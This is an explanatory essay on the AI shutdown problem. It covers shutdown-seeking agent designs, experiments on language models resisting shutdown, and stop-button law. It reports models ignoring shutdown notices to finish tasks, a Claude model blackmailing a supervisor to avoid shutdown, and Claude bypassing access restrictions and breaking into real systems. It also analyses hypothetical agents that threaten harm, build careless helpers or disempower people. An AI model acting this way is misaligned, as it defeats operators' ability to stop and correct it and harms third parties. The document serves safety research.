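Hutter has since become more cautious about interpreting the shortfall as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong arguments that the two tend to coincide. The shortfall could instead mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. Under one rule they study, the agent then assumes the worst. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst is an endless run of zeros, and the agent behaves as it did before. If they range from −1 to 0, the worst is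 an endless run of −1s, so the agent has no reason to seek the shortfall. The reversal therefore depends on interpreting the shortfall as death. The ten-step arithmetic applies without that interpretation to an ordinary learning program that stops counting rewards when its run ends.

Martin and colleagues suggest that an agent that wants to be shut down could serve as a tripwire, because it would shut itself down as soon as it was competent enough to do so. Most tripwires need a written condition, which a clever agent might find a way to avoid meeting, but this one would need none. They call the idea tentative and warn that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

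### A goal that people have to block

Goldstein and Robinson turn this idea into a design. They suggest giving an AI a goal that is easy to define, easy to reach and no use to anyone, then arranging things so that the AI has to do something useful before it can reach the goal. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment". Most attempts to give an AI a safe goal instead try to match the goal to what people want, which is hard to define and achieve.

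The builders need a barrier to shutdown for each ability that worries them. If they worry about hacking, they can put the shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who breaks its cryptographic codes. If they worry about internet access, they can publish the shutdown procedure on a website. If they want to keep a robot in one room, they can put its button in the next room, behind a locked door. If they worry about disobedience, they can order the AI not to shut down. In each case, the AI has to work in order to be shut down unless it gains the ability, in which case it uses that ability to shut itself down.

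Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal like human flourishing. Builders can put a button in the training environment and give a large reward each time the AI presses it. This works even though pressing the button switches the AI off, because the training program records the reward and adjusts the AI before its next run. The same goal would also suit any job, whereas a safe way of specifying paperclip production might not help anyone build an AI that manages a business.

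This benefit is smaller than it looks, because the barrier between the AI and its shutdown button raises the specification problem again. If the AI gets its button in exchange for finished work, somebody has to decide what counts as finished, and the AI has a reason to make poor work look good. Goldstein and Robinson themselves describe an AI that was supposed to learn to pick up a simulated ball but instead learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people judging it. An AI that fooled its judges in this way would get its button without doing the work.

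The second benefit concerns what Goldstein and Robinson call entrenchment. Suppose an AI wants to make at least a thousand paperclips, maximises expected utility, and gives every possibility a probability above zero. After making a million paperclips, it may be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. It can still raise that figure by making more or checking again, so it keeps using resources. An AI that succeeds in shutting down can't do this, since it is no longer running. It is also hard for an AI to be wrong about having shut down. Following Descartes, they point out that an agent wondering whether it still exists can be sure that it does.

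Goldstein and Robinson consider the tripwire perhaps the biggest advantage of this design. If an AI that learns to hack will open its safe and shut itself down, people don't have to watch it for signs of hacking after its release. One worry is that the design gives the AI an extra motive to learn dangerous skills. They reply that such skills are useful for most goals, so other AIs would have about as much reason to acquire them, and would then use them for something other than shutting down.

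### A safety valve between two walls

Conitzer compares a shutdown goal to the valve on a boiler, which opens when the pressure gets too high. His design places the AI inside two nested sandboxes. The builders make the outer one as strong and as slow to break as they can. They make the inner one only strong enough that they would start to worry if the AI got out of it, and put a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button just outside it.

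The AI also needs some way to be useful, such as exchanging text messages with people. It might then be able to talk someone into doing harm on its behalf, even if it cannot break out of the inner sandbox. In Conitzer's terms, the inner sandbox is too strong in that case. The builders should add easier exits, such as puzzles that require working out what other people are thinking but are easier than manipulating a real person. They could also set up a public website that shuts the AI down when anyone visits, and tell the AI about it. An AI that could manipulate people well enough to be dangerous could probably get one of them to open a web page.

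An AI whose primary goal is to be shut down can have a secondary objective, which it works on while it can't reach the shutdown button. Alternatively, shutdown can be its only goal, and people can promise to switch it off if it does a reasonable job. Conitzer expects some AIs to waste time looking for a way to reach the button, but thinks builders can arrange things so that the best plan is to give up quickly and do the work.

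He also sketches a proof that the valve would work. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability. For every dangerous list of scores, he assumes that there is a list with lower scores throughout for which four things are true:

- (a) An AI with at least the lower scores can break out of the inner sandbox.
- (b) Before building the dangerous AI, people will build and finish testing one whose scores fall between the two lists.
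- (c) That AI will immediately break out and press its button.
- (d) People will then immediately stop building stronger AIs.

It follows that nobody ever builds the dangerous AI, because an earlier AI would press its shutdown button first and people would stop development at that point.

Suppose an AI is dangerous once it scores 8 for hacking and 6 for persuasion, and scores of 5 and 4 are enough to get out of the inner sandbox. If the builders test a model that scores 6 and 5, it gets out and shuts down, which warns them. But if they go straight from a model that scores 4 and 3 to one that scores 8 and 6, they get no warning, and assumption (b) is false.

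Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. Assumption (a) holds only if the builders anticipate every dangerous ability, and (b) only if they avoid big jumps in capability. Assumption (c) requires them to have given the AI the right goal. Assumption (d) is about people, and no design for the AI can guarantee it.

### The barriers become the inhibition

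The safe and the inner sandbox are external inhibitions, since the agent's utility function gives them no value. The argument about switches therefore applies to them, with "on" and "off" exchanged. The agent has a reason to remove the barrier because being off serves its goal better than staying on, it knows what is keeping it on, and it may be able to get past the barrier while losing less utility than it gains by shutting down.

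To see how strong the reason is, suppose the agent gets −1 for every hour it runs and nothing once it is off. The builders will open the safe after a job that takes 20 hours, so doing the job is worth −20. The agent could first spend 5 hours trying to crack the safe, with probability $q$ of success. If it fails, it has to do the job as well, and will have run for 25 hours. Trying is better when

$$-5q - 25(1-q) > -20, \quad\text{or}\quad q > 0.25.$$

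An agent that thinks it has a 10% chance of opening the safe does the job instead, while one that thinks it has a 50% chance tries the safe. If the job took only 8 hours, the agent would need a chance above 62.5% to make trying the safe worthwhile. This supports Goldstein and Robinson's advice to make doing what people ask the easiest way for the AI to get shut down.

A paperclip maximiser that gets around its shutdown switch keeps running, and people can no longer stop it. If a shutdown-seeking agent gets past the barrier that keeps it from shutting itself down, it stops running, and its builders lose some work and learn that the barrier was too weak.

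Until it succeeds, however, the agent is searching for ways around its builders, and Soares and colleagues advised against starting that search. Cracking a safe to get shut down is harmless, but other ways of getting shut down are not. The most worrying agent can do serious harm but can't yet reach its button. Conitzer notes that such an agent might accumulate power, possibly in order to shut itself down.

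### Misbehaving to get switched off

The best-known objection is that the agent will manipulate people into switching it off. Under Theorem 2 of the 2015 model, an agent that values being off highly enough will do this. The quickest method may be to do something terrible. If the agent in the last example can get itself switched off within an hour by misbehaving, it receives −1, compared with −20 for doing its job.

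Goldstein and Robinson regard misbehaving to get shut down as a design problem. Suppose an AI is supposed to draw cute animals, but draws disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off. They turn it off, little harm is done, and the builders can change the next version so that misbehaving no longer benefits the AI. One way would be a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it can barely run and cannot speed up the shutdown. If a slow shutdown takes 40 hours, and each hour still lowers the agent's utility by 1, misbehaving has a utility of about −40, so the agent does its job.

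They add that a decisive objection would have to show that good barriers are impossible to build. Thorstad also accepts that an agent might invite shutdown. He leaves the ban on causing shutdown requests out of his version of the shutdown problem, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage people to stop it.

The reply works well for disturbing pictures, where the first offence does little harm and people can learn from it, but less well if the first offence kills people. An agent that can't reach its shutdown button but can damage a power grid may get switched off faster by causing that damage than by doing any honest work.

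If an AI that wants to make staples threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a factory, it risks being shut down instead. A shutdown-seeking agent that makes the same threat to get itself shut down doesn't face that risk, because shutdown is what it wants. However, people lose little by giving in, and the agent can't carry out the threat once it is off. Giving in still rewards the threat, and a version trained on that experience would threaten sooner.

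A slow shutdown avoids rewarding the threat, but it deters the agent only if the agent believes its operators will wait 40 hours. A clever agent can predict that they won't, because they will want it off immediately once it has done something dangerous.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development. Builders could use them to test whether a training process is safe, then use the same process to make AIs with ordinary goals for customers. Customers would not have to deal with manipulative agents, but they would also have no tripwire, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. A training process that is safe for one goal also may not be safe for another.

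### Shutting down too thoroughly

An agent could also reach its goal in a destructive way. If it has access to a bomb, it might blow itself up along with everyone nearby. It might build other AIs to make sure that it has shut down, or spend years arranging the world so that its plan can't fail. If it expects to get only one attempt, it might try to disempower people first so that nobody can interfere.

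Goldstein and Robinson reply that this agent is more likely to succeed by just trying to shut down than by disempowering people, who may notice and block the plan. If people do notice, they can let the agent shut down. Conitzer's design strengthens this reply by putting a fast and reliable button within reach of any agent capable enough to be dangerous. He would also tell the agent to stop quickly and gracefully, and to leave the outer sandbox intact. He admits that "gracefully" is hard to define, and hopes that research on AIs that change the world as little as possible will help.

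The agent's behaviour also depends on how long it wants to stay off. An agent that wants a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off, especially if it has a second goal such as making paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson think that an agent that wants a permanent shutdown has less reason to prepare. But people could always switch such an agent back on, so it may have a reason to make sure that nobody ever can, and the surest ways of doing that would cause terrible harm.

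A narrower goal would help. If the agent counts only the hours of its present run, as in the example with the safe, it loses nothing from a later restart. It loses 1 for each hour it spends on preparations, so it will press a working button at once. But the builders would have to get the agent to count in exactly this way. An agent that cared only about being off eventually, not about when, would lose nothing by preparing for years.

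### Wanting the button, or the way to it

Training might give the agent a slightly different goal than its builders intended. If they reward it for pressing a shutdown button, it may come to care about pressing the button rather than about being shut down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal into the reward system, with negative rewards for running, as in the work of Martin and colleagues. Conitzer argues that an agent that wants the button pressed may find a way to press it without shutting down, and that an agent that wants to be off may find some other, worse way to stop. He suggests combining the two goals, so that the agent wants to shut down by pressing the button.

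A different mistake can produce an agent that wants to stay on. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study reward functions that give credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for shutting down and, as encouragement, 1 each time it walks up to the button. Once it shuts down, it can never earn anything again. If it keeps walking up to the button and back, it earns 1 every two steps. This matches the reward for shutting down after 20 steps and reaches 500 after 1,000 steps, so the AI's best plan is never to press the button.

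Builders might make this mistake without noticing. In a common training method, people compare short clips of an AI's behaviour, and a program works out a reward function from their choices. People will tend to prefer a clip that ends with the AI beside its button, because they expect it to press the button next. The resulting function may reward the AI for standing there, whether or not it presses the button. Marklund and colleagues describe an AI that learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function of this kind. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

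They prove that in a simple world with three states, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour when the goal is hard to revisit and the step before it is easy to repeat. They argue that this applies to shutdown, but don't prove it as a separate theorem. Shutdown fits the pattern well, since an agent that is off can't go back and shut down again.

Builders who write the reward function can avoid the problem by subtracting 1 from the AI's reward each time it walks away from the button, so that pacing back and forth earns no net reward. They could also reward only the shutdown itself, though an AI that gets no credit for partial progress usually learns more slowly. Neither fix helps much when the reward function is learned from people's choices, because the builders may not know which steps it rewards.

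### Copies, restarts and helpers

An agent that wants to be shut down needs some idea of what counts as itself. A language model can run in thousands of separate sessions at once, all using the same file of learned parameters. Ending one session doesn't stop the others, and the file remains even after every session ends. If the agent's idea of itself is too narrow, it can stop while its copies keep running.

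It may be worse for an agent to have too broad an idea of itself. Goldstein and Robinson say an agent is particularly dangerous if it regards itself as identical with all its copies and similar versions, because it might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off for good. They also mention an agent that learns to maximise the number of times it shuts down, which would need people or another system to keep switching it back on.

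A similar problem arises if the agent builds other AIs to help it. If people promise to switch an agent off once it has made enough paperclips, it may build helpers to speed up the work, and its goal doesn't require them to want shutdown too. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent, like its own builders, doesn't want the AIs it builds to behave unpredictably. They argue that a shutdown goal is a simple way to make almost any AI safe, so the agent might well choose to give its helpers one.

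That reply is convincing only while the agent needs its helpers to behave. Suppose it can build a safe helper and finish the job in 20 hours, or build a careless one and finish in 10. The careless helper will cause no trouble until a week later. At −1 per hour, the safe helper is worth −20 to the agent and the careless one is worth −10. The agent builds the careless one, because it will be off before anything goes wrong and, unlike its builders, it doesn't care what happens after that.

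Conitzer suggests that the agent might delay its own shutdown to help other AIs with theirs. Its help can't cause them to help it in return, but if they reason as it does, its decision to help is evidence that they will decide the same way. Under some theories of rational choice, it should act on that evidence. He suggests making the goal "to shut yourself down without outside help from other AIs", which might prevent this. He admits that such worries seem fanciful for present systems, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated a more capable AI's thinking is.

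### Users who prefer a model that keeps running

Even if the agent works as designed, people may not want it. A company whose AI switches itself off halfway through a job will be tempted to make the inner sandbox a little stronger and start again. Conitzer thinks this could be reasonable if people first worked out what had happened and had good grounds for thinking the new version safe. If they strengthen the sandbox each time just to get the work done, the valve no longer protects anyone. Competing companies might each accept a bit more risk than the last. Some might leave the valve out altogether to save the little time the AI spends looking for its button.

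A model's shutdown goal can disappear without anyone deliberately removing it. Suppose that one in ten versions of a model lacks the goal, and that in each round of development the company drops half of the versions that have it, only because they stopped before finishing their work. After five rounds, about 78% of the remaining versions lack the goal.

Goldstein and Robinson call the lost work a "safety tax" and accept that a high tax will lead some firms to build dangerous AIs without the safeguard. Their plan to use shutdown-seeking agents only in development lowers the tax, but neither the plan nor any other feature of the agent stops a developer from avoiding the tax entirely. Most safety measures have this weakness, but it is worse for this one because the safeguard works by shutting the product down.

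### An agent that defends its shutdown goal

A shutdown-seeking agent may resist its builders' attempts to correct a mistaken goal, because it will be less likely to shut down if it no longer wants to. It is therefore not fully corrigible, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge. They think it can still be safe because it will always let people switch it off.

People can usually change the goal of an agent that wants to be shut down, because it welcomes being switched off and they can rewrite its goal while it isn't running. This is harder if the agent expects the rewrite and cares about what happens after the restart. An agent that wants to stay off permanently, unlike one that cares only about its present run, has a reason to prevent anyone from reviving it with a different goal.

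The agent might also lose its goal on its own. Goldstein and Robinson point out that people sometimes change what they want on a whim, and that an AI able to do the same might stop wanting to be shut down. Conitzer worries more about conflicting instructions. If an AI has previously been trained to complete every objective it receives, it may put off shutting down until it has finished the secondary objective, even though it was instructed to shut down first and quickly.

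### What a working valve would leave unsolved

If the agent has the right goal, a suitable barrier and responsible owners, it switches itself off when it becomes more capable than they expected, and they learn that their containment was too weak before anyone gets hurt. They don't have to judge how dangerous the agent is while it is running, as they would if they relied on their own switch.

The shutdown goal gives much less protection if the AI never reaches its button. The AI then works on its secondary objective, and if that objective is badly chosen, the AI can do any harm its abilities allow. Conitzer recommends using every other available safety technique on the secondary objective and keeping the shutdown goal as a failsafe. The shutdown goal also doesn't protect against an AI that hides a different, dangerous goal. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that such an AI could behave well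 in every test to get released.

The valve also limits how useful an AI can be. An agent that can get past any barrier people can build will stop before it has done any work, so the method doesn't work for systems whose abilities far exceed people's ability to build barriers. People may also come to depend on an agent that finds a way out only after years. Conitzer suggests exits that an AI will either find right away or never find. He warns, though, that older models could also learn the way out from a widely publicised discovery, leaving people with nothing to fall back on.

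## Experiments and incidents with trained systems

Early experiments on shutdown used small simulated agents like the one that ran Holtman's car factory. The designers wrote the agents' reward functions, so they knew what the agents were maximising. More recent experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers give these models software tools and a task to finish.

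The argument about shutdown switches applies less exactly to these models, because nobody has shown that a language model maximises a fixed utility function, and its task usually comes from instructions that last for one session. A model given a list of maths problems may care for an hour about solving them, or it may only be doing what someone asked. Experiments can show whether it treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task, but not what it values for its own sake.

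### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment, publishing its first results in 2025 and a journal version in 2026. According to Thorstad, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, notified each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

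The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when their instructions didn't mention it. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown ahead of everything else.

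Thorstad doesn't find the high starting rates surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also cautions that this is one study of one task with no serious harm at stake, and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The last point holds only when the models are instructed to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, so their compliance depended on a sentence that a user could easily leave out.

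### What a clearer instruction changes

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied to an early version of these results in July 2025. They argued that the models resisted because they had unclear instructions, which were to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. Thorstad reports that clearer instructions ended the resistance in all three models the researchers tested.

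They began with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version of the test 1,000 times. Their standard was stricter than Palisade's because they counted it as a failure if a model did anything else before complying.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Put shutdown ahead of all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
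| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| No mention of shutdown, and the notice comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows help distinguish pursuing a task from wanting to survive. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have more reason to resist when a newer model was about to replace it, whether or not it had finished the maths problems, while a model that only wanted to finish the problems would have no reason to resist once it had finished them. The results fit the second description better.

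These results don't rule out a weak preference for survival. A model might have one and still follow a clear instruction. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. And Gemini may not have believed it was in danger, since it often considered in its written reasoning whether the notice was part of the puzzle.

The DeepMind results are evidence against a separate drive for self-preservation, but they are compatible with the argument about switches, which does not depend on a wish to survive. The argument is that agents treat a stop as an obstacle when it prevents them from finishing a task. A model that gets past a shutdown to finish some maths problems is behaving much like the coffee robot that disables its switch.

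The clearer instruction also brings the test closer to giving an AI a conditional goal of shutting itself down. In the original version, the assignment gave the model no reason to value shutting down. The clearer instruction made shutdown part of the assignment by putting it first, and resistance fell sharply or disappeared. The comparison is loose, because a developer can change an instruction at any time and a model may follow it without valuing shutdown.

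How reassuring this is depends on how well instructions control a model's behaviour. If developers can set a model's priorities in plain language, they can put stopping first in every session. But an instruction about shutdown may not prevent other unwanted ways of finishing a task. The wording also matters, since Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than the DeepMind researchers' own when the researchers tried them in their version of the test.

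### Blackmail to prevent a shutdown

Palisade's models faced a shutdown that was already on its way. In another 2025 experiment, which Thorstad also describes, a model could try to persuade the person planning the shutdown to cancel it. Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor meant to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

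Claude's blackmail threats look like the manipulation that Soares and colleagues predicted, but they have another possible explanation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the model may have been imitating AIs in stories, rather than reasoning that blackmail would help it achieve a goal.

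That would make the experiment weaker evidence for the argument about switches, though the supervisor would be no better off. It would also suggest that developers could address the behavior by changing what a model learns about how AIs behave, without changing its goals. Gulf News reported Anthropic's claim that newer models no longer behave this way at all. In a later article on related failures, Anthropic more cautiously described "substantial progress" on the original blackmail tests.

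### Sixty-three thousand interruptions

A model's response to shutdown in one invented scenario may tell us little about how it would respond during ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to turn any recorded session into a shutdown test. The researchers cut the recording at a chosen point, insert a request to stop, and see how a model responds.

The experiment used 50 sessions from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 consists of tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-chat contains recordings of real developers working with an AI. Seven models received six versions of the request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from a trusted operator.

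The models failed to stop in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Postponing the shutdown, refusing it, and carrying on with the task all counted as failures. Individual results varied widely. On SWE-chat, for example, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 18.2% of the tests that used the plainest request, "Stop now, please."

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature system, using 300 responses from each model on each benchmark. In a further 32 runs per model, they hid a shutdown request in a file or search result that the model would read during its task. The right response was to ignore the request, since anyone might have put it there.

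| Model | SWE-bench failures, with check | Without check | Terminal-Bench failures, with check | Without check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
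| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Twelve of the fourteen failure rates were higher without the signature system. Anthropic's Fable 5 never failed on Terminal-Bench with the system but failed 23% of the time without it, and it ignored all but one of the hidden requests. That pattern suggests it was cautious about who was asking more than determined to keep running. Gemini stopped for almost anyone, so a stranger could stop it as easily as its operators could.

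Doubt may not explain the whole difference. The signature system also gave models explicit instructions on how to stop. Without it, in 77% of the failures the model neither stopped nor refused, but usually kept working.

Some models kept working after a check had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. These cases made up 61% of the failures on SWE-chat, or a little under 1% of all tests there. In one test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair.

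A separate AI model sorted the reasons the tested models gave. The most common reason on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious (39% of failures), and on SWE-chat it was that the task took priority (26%). A stated reason may not be the real cause, and more than half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no reason. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop and failed mostly on form, by choosing the option for postponing.

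In all three settings, models failed least often when they were told in the request that someone had cancelled the task and wouldn't use their work. This fits the DeepMind finding that models comply once they have nothing left to finish. On SWE-bench, models failed most often when they were warned that they had used 95% of their computing budget and then ordered to stop. Kimi responded to the warning by hurrying to finish.

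If models resist in order to finish, we might expect them to resist more when they are nearly done. On SWE-bench, the failure rate did rise, from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because models were less likely to find late requests suspicious. On SWE-chat, it hardly changed.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark transcripts scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. Those from SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave transcripts of real use. Of the three failure rates, SWE-chat's 1.4% is therefore probably the best guide to how these models would behave with real developers.

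The results show only how the models respond to a request. The tests on the two benchmarks blocked any commands the models tried to run, and a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that a process has ended. A model that talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the tests cover only goals in a model's instructions, not goals it may have picked up in training.

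### Working round a restriction

Outside shutdown tests, models have sometimes bypassed a restriction when they could have stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted real forms that it shouldn't have, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

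Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence. When Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it looked for another way to do it. The restrictions it bypassed were external inhibitions, much like a shutdown switch, because nothing in the task gave the model a reason to value them.

But nobody in these cases was trying to switch Claude off, and Claude did nothing to make that harder. A model can learn to obey stop requests without learning to respect other limits, or the reverse, so an agent may get around a paywall and still stop as soon as its operator tells it to.

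Some of the cases were simpler mistakes. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in forms but stop before the final submission. It submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. In another case, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but didn't mention submitting forms.

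More serious incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

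That rate of 21% comes from a situation that made misbehavior likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, in which Claude broke into real systems after its instructions wrongly stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. Most of those sessions gave the model no similar opportunity, so neither the 21% nor the search result measures how often a model would bypass a restriction if it had a motive and a way to do so.

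### Training models to be neutral about when they stop

Researchers have run training experiments on Thornley's proposal, an agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs. Thornley and colleagues first trained simple agents to collect coins in a small grid, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this work to language models and to neural-network agents in grids the agents had never seen, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

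In each grid, the agent can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same grid 32 times in a row and can't remember which run lengths it chose before. On run $i$, the reward for collecting a coin of value $c$ is

$$r = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ counts the earlier runs of the length it has now chosen, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.9.

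Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the longer one in all of its first four runs. If it chooses the longer one again, its reward is multiplied by $0.9^{4-2} = 0.81$. If it switches to the shorter one, its reward is multiplied by $0.9^{0-2} \approx 1.23$. The agent therefore does best by choosing both lengths equally often, and since it can't keep count, it has to choose at random. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage longer runs would otherwise have, but the agent still has a reason to collect as much as possible in a run of either length.

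Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms. In unfamiliar grids, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between two run lengths. The agents were also 11% and 18% more useful, for the run lengths they chose, than ordinarily trained agents, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids.

The tests on language models are more relevant to shutdown. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B chose the longer run with an average probability of 0.995, and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.789. After training, both averages were close to 0.5.

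The team then gave the models 500 new problems in which they could make a later shutdown more likely. Making it more likely raised the expected score overall but lowered the score for a run of any given length, so an ordinary maximiser would do it and a fully neutral agent never would. Qwen's average probability of choosing this option fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. For both models, it was the most likely choice on more than half of the problems before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards.

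No one should rely on a model that interferes with its shutdown three times in ten, but the training did carry over to a kind of problem the models hadn't practised. Llama learned something cruder than neutrality. It became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, in which case a neutral agent should do it.

In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was given a scenario in which it could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%. In all these tests, the models picked from a list of options in a written description of a game, with no real task or shutdown switch involved.

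### No reported test of a shutdown goal

Cullen and colleagues' survey of proposals includes giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down. They name three proposals with experimental support: neutrality training, Hudson's method of rewarding agents as if they could refuse a shutdown without giving anything up, and learning algorithms designed to tolerate interruption. They report no experiment on a shutdown goal. They say many of the proposals are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on today's agents.

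The experiments on trained models therefore provide much more evidence about stops that an agent has no reason to value than about an agent whose goal is to be off. The clearer instructions in the maths tests come closest to a conditional shutdown goal, but they don't show how a model would behave if being off had been its goal from the start.

A small version of that test looks feasible. Researchers could train an agent in a grid with a one-point penalty for every step it runs, lock its off-button until it has collected enough coins, and see when it collects the coins and when it looks for a way past the lock. Testing the tripwire in a language model would be harder, because a model that stayed inside its inner sandbox might be too weak to get out, or might never have learned to seek the button.

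## What developers and regulators rely on

The European Union's AI Act requires a way for people to stop high-risk systems, and Microsoft's draft rules for its own models require them not to resist being stopped. Current rules like these don't depend on giving a system a goal of shutting itself down.

### Stop buttons in law

Under the AI Act, people must be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. The company that builds the system must provide the button, and the organisation that uses the system must oversee it. But as the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, the Act doesn't settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

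Most other rules require less. Perez surveyed forty documents on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI systems. No American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Perez also found that no leading developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

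The US government therefore had to improvise in June 2026, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and it had fully restored access by July 1. The episode shows that a company can cut off a model it hosts whatever the model's goals are, although this was an easy case because the models did nothing to prevent the withdrawal.

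### The case for a stop outside the agent

An external stop doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Perez explains this by distinguishing a model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. If operators revoke the program's password, nothing the model writes will send the email.

An imposed switch is enough for any system that can't affect its own controls, such as MuZero. It also suits settings where people want to be able to stop the system regardless of what its software is like. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for brakes on AI that controls electrical grids, water systems or city traffic, as Mobile World Live's *Microsoft president calls for AI human safety breaks* reported.

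Perez argues that because theorems about shutdown show that builders can't guarantee a stop from inside the agent, the law should require limits on what the agent can do and controls that it cannot "alter, disable, or circumvent". He also cites a result by Benavoli and colleagues that no finite penalty can make defying a shutdown order strictly impermissible, so designers who want an obedient agent have to rank the order above every other objective. That ranking works only if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe halt.

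The theorems support only part of this conclusion. They show how particular designs fail under particular assumptions, but don't prove that every internal method must fail. They also imply that many agents would have a reason to get around an external control. A control that the agent cannot circumvent would solve the problem, but developers still have to build one.

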